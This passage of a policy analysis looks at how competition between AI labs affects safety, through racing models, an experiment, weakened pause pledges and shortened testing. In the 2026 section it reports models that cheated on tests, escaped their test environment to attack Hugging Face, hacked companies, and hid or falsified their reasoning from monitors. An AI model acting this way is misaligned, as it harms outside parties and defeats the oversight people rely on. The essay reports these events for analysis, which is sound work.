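If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers are careless and benefit from it. Above 78%, they are careful. In between is the race to the bottom, where carelessness spreads even though they would all do better by being careful. As the number of developers rises above two, this range widens until it covers everything above 33%, because it becomes more likely that at least one developer is careless, and that developer will win.

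The pressure to cut safety depends on how soon a developer expects AGI. A developer who expects it in two years has more reason to hurry than one who expects it in 50, because in a long race regular income matters more than the distant prize, and careful developers usually do better.

Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking, both in short races where the risk is low and in some long ones. That does not follow for AI that could harm the public, because they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Even when their model lets a setback hurt others, it includes only harm to other developers in the race.

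### Dividing an industry among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that more competition makes a race to AGI more dangerous. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

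They also find a critical number of firms. Above it, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An example with made-up numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm values winning safely at 100 and a catastrophe at −300, and AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. Then winning is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60.

If a rival wins, the firm faces the same danger without getting the prize, an outcome worth −120. The firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, because that is worth 0. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, −60 is better than −120. This could help explain why people who run AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology.

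The danger subtracts 120 whether the firm wins or loses, so it doesn't affect the decision. Tan uses the same idea in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI despite acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. The argument's weak point is that a firm's entry may itself add to the danger. If joining the race raised the risk from 40% to more than 55%, the firm in this example should stay out, even if it were certain to win.

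Giving every firm more chips always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* therefore suggests, as one option, limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The researchers also expect that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals will slow down too.

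### When a leader can afford to wait

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government's help. At any moment, each firm can choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g, below 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the stronger firm's AI gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle.

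A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The firms are "pacing" if both advance only as fast as safety knowledge. Let λ be the rate at which disasters would strike if both raced, averaged in a particular way. For firms that start level, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not stable.
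- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

If both firms slow down, each loses some growth but also suffers less from its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone loses growth without that benefit, so its threshold is higher. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for slowing down together and 1 for slowing down alone. At a disaster rate of 0.9, both firms would earn more by slowing down together. But in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5% less if it slows down for a while against a rival that never does.

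In the middle range, a firm that expects its rival to pace does best by pacing too, so the two firms need to trust each other more than they need to be forced to pace. This differs from the usual picture of an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects that picture.

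When developers pace, the follower always goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may pause to let both safety knowledge and its rival catch up, but if safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader stops waiting and races forever.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle range. A firm that develops a stronger model internally can build a lead before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival then starts to race. The longer firms can hide their models, the more tempting this is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could help by revealing progress before release.

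Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that information makes a race more dangerous. But teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information to see how close the race is but not to catch a cheat. Real developers can respond to one another for years, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness more convincing. Still, openness about capabilities could do harm if rivals only learned how far behind they were and did not reach any agreement.

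In the model, safety knowledge improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, so the model can explain when firms would slow down but not how much safety research they would do.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry?

Labs would have reasons to hurry even if nobody could beat them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates three motives:

- Discounting: money is worth more now than later.
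- Shared hazard: each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for everyone.
- The contest: arriving early improves a lab's chance of becoming the market leader.

The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It asks how much safer one more month would have to make the industry before a lab accepted the delay. With N labs, the answer is

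Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of what all the labs stand to gain. For three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. Discounting then contributes 0.25%, shared hazard 0.5% and the contest 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. If one rule applied to all three labs, only the 0.25% from discounting would remain, because delaying them all equally would not change who won.

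| Scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a head start half as valuable | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on making models more capable. Gan then set the strength of the contest to whatever would make labs race that hard, given the other two motives. The model does not show that the contest is the main motive, because that result depends on how hard Gan assumed the labs would race.

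The contest's share also depends on which factor is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one lab can achieve by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

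Extra safety work is also partly self-defeating in this model, because labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder. If every lab raises safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4%.

Full openness would end the competition between labs, because no lab can get ahead if every lab publishes its findings immediately. Publishing a model's weights is much less open than that, since developers usually do it after a delay and keep some of their research private.

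### An experiment with 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as such models predict. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose a safe move, worth one step, or an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps and more money. A game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

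Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The analysis covers 338 people.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but 56% of moves were unsafe in both groups. They also expected people who liked gambling to make more unsafe moves, but found no such link. In a group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, more of the moves were unsafe (64%).

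The first result does not fit well with Han and colleagues' model of short races. At 1.5 times the speed, the model's thresholds are 33% and 78%. The three groups fall on different sides of these thresholds, so under the model people should have been mostly careless at 60% and mostly careful at 90%. The thresholds apply only roughly, because the prize in the experiment was smaller than in the model, relative to the income from each round.

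The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win, and even in the 90% group it brings only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who makes that one move can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and tying. A little carelessness was therefore a good bet in every group, just as slightly undercutting the leader can be in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

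After the main predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. But in the form of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others, the link was weaker and just missed statistical significance.

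The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker still. People who were behind made more unsafe moves mainly when both players had just played safe, and this result was significant in only one of the two full analyses. When both had just made an unsafe move, the player in front was the one estimated to be more likely to make another. A simpler analysis that didn't separate these cases showed no clear effect of being behind.

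The experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and there were no solo players to compare them with. The setback also hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. And people playing for a few pounds may behave very differently from a company with a board, regulators and a reputation. The experiment is some evidence that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another, but only weak evidence about AI companies.

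### Does safety slow a developer down?

In all of these models, developers have to trade off safety against speed, at least to some extent. This trade-off clearly applies to a pause or a long series of tests before a release, but less clearly to safety research, some of which also improves the product.

A rough calculation suggests that a developer would gain little by dropping its safety research. Gan assumes that four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast. On that assumption, if Anthropic moved the 6% of research computing that it estimated for safety in July to other research, that research would speed up by about 3%, or 11 days a year. By comparison, the delay to its next model is at least six weeks.

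This leaves out staff, who may be scarcer than chips. But it suggests that competition would lead developers to shorten delays and weaken pause pledges before they cut research. A developer under pressure could weaken its pledge to pause and still publish as many safety papers as before.

If cutting safety saved almost no time, competing developers would have little reason to do it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to a large μ, and the risk then falls towards zero. Safety methods that take less time would therefore make AI safer and also give developers less reason to skip them.

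### Does the winner take most?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI decides everything. That hasn't happened so far, since several companies sell advanced models and customers can switch between them. But the assumption is about future AI, and an AI that could improve itself might turn its developer's lead of a few months into a permanent one.

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied when an early lead in AI would become lasting dominance. It describes a feedback loop in which a leader uses its AI throughout the economy and reinvests the gains in better AI, until rivals can no longer catch up. An essay called *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that there is no single finish line or victor, and that the United States and China are on different paths to AI leadership. Both works are about countries. A company might find it harder to keep a lead, because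 its staff can leave and take what they know to a competitor.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. In Gan's scenario, making a head start half as valuable cuts the risk from 75% to 49%.

How hard developers race may depend more on what they believe the winner will gain than on what the winner would actually gain. If they all think the winner will take everything, they will race as though that were true. Executives who describe AI as a race for permanent dominance may therefore make its development more dangerous, even if they are wrong.

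### Do buyers reward safety?

Most of these models leave customers out. Gan counts only what labs stand to gain at the end, and the experiment had no buyers. The exception is Han and colleagues' model, where in each round people may find out that a developer has been careless and refuse to use its product.

By their figures, a careless developer earns 2.4 per round against a careful one if nobody notices, whereas two careful developers earn 1 each, leaving aside the final prize and the risk of a setback. Buyers would therefore need to catch carelessness more than 58% of the time to remove the incentive for it.

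Business customers may well be that vigilant about everyday reliability, but they are much less likely to notice that a developer has skipped its tests for catastrophic risks. Some don't act even on problems they know about, as when Microsoft kept offering Grok. The assumption that buyers don't reward safety is therefore fairly good for catastrophic risk, which most of the models are about, though it is poor for ordinary product safety.

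### What the models predict for leaders and laggards

| Model | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, all capabilities known | Safer the further ahead it is | Takes fewer precautions than the leader |
| Armstrong and colleagues, each team knows only its own | Takes more precautions because it is strong | Takes fewer because it is weak |
| Han and colleagues | Careless in a short race unless the risk is high | The same, and may copy a careless rival |
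| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Favours speed more as firms are added | The same |
| Fudenberg and Koh, when firms pace | May pause if safety knowledge is not too far behind | Goes at full speed until it catches up |
| Gan | All labs start level; one that slows down gives up some of its chance of winning | Rivals of a lab that slows down do so only partly |

The three leading labs build the strongest AI models and also do the most safety work. That fits the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which teams know only their own capability. It fits less well with the version in which teams also know each other's capabilities, because a close race at the top should then lead the leaders to take hardly any safety precautions. The pattern also fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which only the leader has a reason to wait. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next AI model is the kind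 of pause they describe.

The Chinese developers also did more safety work in late 2026 as the gap narrowed, which suggests that a narrowing gap doesn't always make developers cut corners. But they may have been responding to hints from their government, a factor these models leave out.

Being behind can't fully explain weak safety work either. Meta's safety work improved while it was still trying to catch up with the leading labs on capability. The improvement followed a change of leadership, which none of the models of competition accounts for.

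## Has competition changed what the leading labs do?

Competition has probably weakened the leading labs' promises to pause, and it seems to have shortened some of OpenAI's safety tests. There is much less evidence that it has reduced their safety research. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted delays that would be surprising in an all-out race.

### The pause pledges, old and new

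Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model was about to need stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide, the company would pause.

The pledge always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI policy think tank GovAI, traces it through the pledge's versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

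Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, contains no general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever others do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations on that list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which used to be one of Anthropic's own commitments.

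Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every developer had the new policy, they could all wait for another to raise its safeguards first, whereas under the old one they could all keep strong safeguards as long as nobody lowered theirs.

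Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the rating was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the rating was high or lower. In April 2025 it replaced this with a looser rule that allowed it to release a model with "high" abilities if it judged the safeguards sufficient.

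The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the decision, and check that relaxing the rules would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

Google DeepMind's pledge was loose from the start. In May 2024 it said that if safeguards were not ready in time, it would put a model on hold or take other measures, such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

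Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the pledge depend partly on what competitors release, even though it has no separate clause about them. If a rival has already released a model that can help someone make a weapon, an equally capable model from Meta would not "uniquely enable" that.

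| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To pause if it lacked the safeguards a model needed (2023) | No general promise to pause; the strongest safeguards depend on rivals (2026) |
| OpenAI | To release only models with a remaining risk of "medium" or lower (2023) | May release "high" models with enough safeguards, and may relax its rules if a rival releases a risky model without them (2025) |
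| Google DeepMind | To hold a model back, or take other measures, until safeguards were ready (2024) | Measures may depend on whether other developers take similar ones (2025) |
| Meta | To stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe (2025) | A weaker pledge, in the judgement of the Index's reviewers (2026) |

The reviewers accused all four companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

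### The companies' reasons

Anthropic's main reason for changing its pledge is that one company's caution may not make the world safer. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the pledge because of competition it expected, not because it had already lost its position by pausing.

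The Pentagon dispute suggests the worry is realistic. Within hours of the department cutting off Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement allows a wide range of military uses. Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the Pentagon, but it may have had much less effect on what the Pentagon could do.

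Google DeepMind gives a similar reason, and OpenAI's clause on competitors relies on the same idea. The argument is strongest for misuse. A terrorist will choose the model with the fewest safeguards, so extra protection on the others achieves little. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each uncontrolled system adds to the danger. If two companies each have a model with an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%. Either company could reduce that to 10% by making its own model safe, even if the other did nothing.

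Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. This criticism is fair, but letting outsiders decide when a model had reached a threshold could also have solved the problem.

Critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new rules. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. One reader of the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic's employees had never told them the pledge depended on what other companies did. Anyone who read the footnote could have known about this condition, but Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

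Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see more merit in it. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. They also welcome the addition of a public list of safety goals and of a Risk Report, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The reports also cover some models used only internally. But Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum safety headcount or budget, neither of which depends on what competitors do.

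### Less time for testing

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the clearest case of a rival affecting a lab's safety work. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to present the model before Google's annual developer conference and gave safety staff nine days to test it. The staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. People familiar with the project told the newspaper that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI told the Washington Post that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful.

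In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a new OpenAI model were getting only days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automated tests save time, but they are worse at finding dangers that nobody has thought of.

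System cards have also come out late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the safety report about three weeks later. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The companies may have been rushing to beat each other, but they may also have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up, so late reports are weaker evidence of competitive pressure than the nine days for GPT-4o.

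### The teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI has closed three teams that worked on the long-term consequences of AI. After it disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, Jan Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, wrote as he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

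These closures are weaker evidence about competition than they seem. The first two happened as the teams' leaders left, so internal disagreements may explain them at least as well as pressure from rivals. OpenAI also moved some of the work to other teams, and its output of safety papers later recovered. A company that wanted to save money on safety would probably not have kept publishing at the same rate.

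But a safety team can have influence that does not show up in its papers. OpenAI publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team, though it kept that promise poorly. When a company disperses such a team among product and research groups, nobody may have the job of asking whether the company should slow down.

### Escapes and delays in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on an internal test broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off, and that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

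Alan Chan of GovAI thought weak internal safeguards might have contributed to some of the incidents. Testers have a good reason to switch off a model's refusals, but no similar reason to leave the model unmonitored. Haste could explain the lack of monitoring, but so could a mistaken belief that the test environments were secure.

The labs responded by slowing down, at least for a while. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said the Hugging Face attack had changed how the labs thought about building stronger models safely.

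Anthropic took the opposite position that month. It published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. OpenAI's willingness to delay Astra while Anthropic carried on suggests that rivalry does not always push both companies towards less caution.

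The delay was short, though. On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely, but at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Four days earlier it had started training a significantly more powerful model. In late September, after another escape, it paused training for the second time in three months.

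A lab can still use a model internally while delaying its release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release a stronger system it called "Model 2", but that its staff used that model and Mythos 5 heavily for coding and generating data. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the lab can still use it to build the next one faster, and the model can still escape. A pause in training or internal use is therefore better evidence of restraint than a late launch.

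### What insiders say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no other company to be as careful.

In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) reports that two people who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

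Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon. Huamani (2026) notes in *'Gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

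The broadest account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), came out in November and drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

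Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also mentioned the delay to its next model, which Amodei described in full six days later.

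People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and Mills's sources were anonymous. But Hubinger and Marks gave their names while still employed by the company they were criticising, which makes their statements harder to dismiss. Taken as a whole, the testimony is good evidence that many people inside the labs feel pressure to move faster than they think is safe. It is weaker evidence that the labs cut safety research, because few of these people alleged that.

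### Must a careful developer lead?

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company's wish to be responsible has itself sped up the race. He thinks Anthropic's staff sincerely believe that the world is better off if the people who build AGI understand its dangers. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and compromises on safety that keep it ahead become easier to justify.

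Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh believes this put pressure on OpenAI and Google to do the same.

He also argues that Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to justify racing them. He says this affected him too and that he had been "far too cynical" about Sam Altman, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

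The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let q be the chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and r the chance if a rival does. Staying at the frontier raises Anthropic's chance of being first by w. But it also speeds up the race, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by d whoever wins. Finally, Anthropic's example may make other developers more careful and raise that chance by u. Staying at the frontier is then worthwhile if

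w(q − r) + u > d.

Suppose w is 0.4, q is 0.8 and r is 0.4, and Anthropic's example has no effect. Staying at the frontier then helps as long as the harm from the extra speed is less than 16 percentage points. If r is 0.7, the limit falls to 4 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic's opinion of its rivals matters so much to its case.

Amodei's defence depends mostly on Anthropic's influence over its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt Anthropic's published safety methods and copy its practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits "a real tension", because being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also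 accelerates the field.

He rejects a complete halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the technology has great benefits, and because he believes developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could make AI safe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety, and draws other companies into both. This is a bad tradeoff if, as he thinks, even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its influence while doing less to speed up the race to superintelligence.

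In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) doubts that Anthropic's lead will help much anyway. CA23 interprets the company's plan as building the most capable AI it can control and then pausing to use its lead for alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. The pause would then be shorter than the six weeks by which Anthropic has already delayed its next model.

Zarkesh is most persuasive about the temptation to think badly of rivals, because that temptation would affect even people with good motives. His claim that Anthropic has significantly accelerated AI is harder to judge, since OpenAI and Google had their own reasons to hurry. The effects of Anthropic's example are easier to check.

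### Have rivals followed Anthropic?

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks. This is the best evidence for the Race to the Top, but the Seoul summit set a public deadline for frameworks, so governments deserve part of the credit.

Bad practices can spread in the same way. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024. Google DeepMind added a similar condition four months later, and OpenAI followed two months after that. They may not have copied Anthropic, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also suggested wording for such clauses. Still, given this history, Williams and Freund were reasonable to fear that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their pledges without adding anything in return.

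In late 2026 Anthropic took some more demanding steps. It gave evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Johnson also reports that Anthropic paused the general release of some new models because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and limited staff use of another while it improved its monitoring. Most of these steps slowed the company down, which makes them more convincing than a new policy document.

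Anthropic also drew the staff it moved to safety from the teams that matter most in a race. The more than 100 technical employees had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Moving them slows capabilities work and adds to alignment work.

A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, and Amodei points out that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is short compared with the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks of work is worth 12 weeks at the old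 speed, and a full year brings 52 extra weeks of progress. Even if all research had stopped during the delay, Anthropic would have lost less than a quarter of what it gains in a year from the acceleration.

### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Amodei took up the idea in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

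1. Each leading developer admits independent evaluators and gives them the access of an employee. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that everyone is complying.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive people and hack computers, so he expected an extra year or two of studying them to reduce the risk greatly.

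*The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk quickly backed the essay and that Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously. President Trump called the idea of a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, as The New Voice of Ukraine (2026) reports in *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. His opposition matters because, as Amodei acknowledges, some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's support.

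Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his company was winning it. A slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. But that motive does not explain why Altman and Musk supported the proposal, since their companies would have given up a chance to overtake Anthropic. They gave up little by expressing support, though, and both companies kept developing stronger models.

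Any agreement needs a way to measure progress. In November, OpenAI published the record of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over n tokens is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

and the perplexity is eᴸ. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing between four equally likely options. Lower numbers generally mean a more capable model. METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

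OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using such measurements for industry-wide limits, and Altman called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" and thinks outsiders underestimate what OpenAI gave away, because labs guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that rivals would publish theirs. The disclosure also fits the theory that developers find it easier to slow down when they can see one another's progress.

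The measure has serious weaknesses. Loss is a poor guide to how dangerous a finished model is, because later training can add abilities and safeguards can restrict them. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, so competitors would need a common test that none of them had trained on. A limit on pretraining would also hold back a developer less if it was especially good at the later stages of training. Zarkesh accepts that OpenAI may prefer this measure partly because it would help OpenAI.

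Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability until their safeguards catch up. This approach is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Zarkesh expects every lab to find reasonable objections to any scheme that would hurt its position. He also doubts that Anthropic can persuade rivals it has offended, saying "it is difficult to lead them by example".

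### Other explanations for the weaker pledges

Developers know more about AI's dangers than they did in 2023, and some of the changes reflect this. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons, perhaps because the company now thinks models are unlikely to add much to those risks. But better knowledge does not explain why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its leaders have become more worried about loss of control since 2023, which would give the company more reason to keep the promise.

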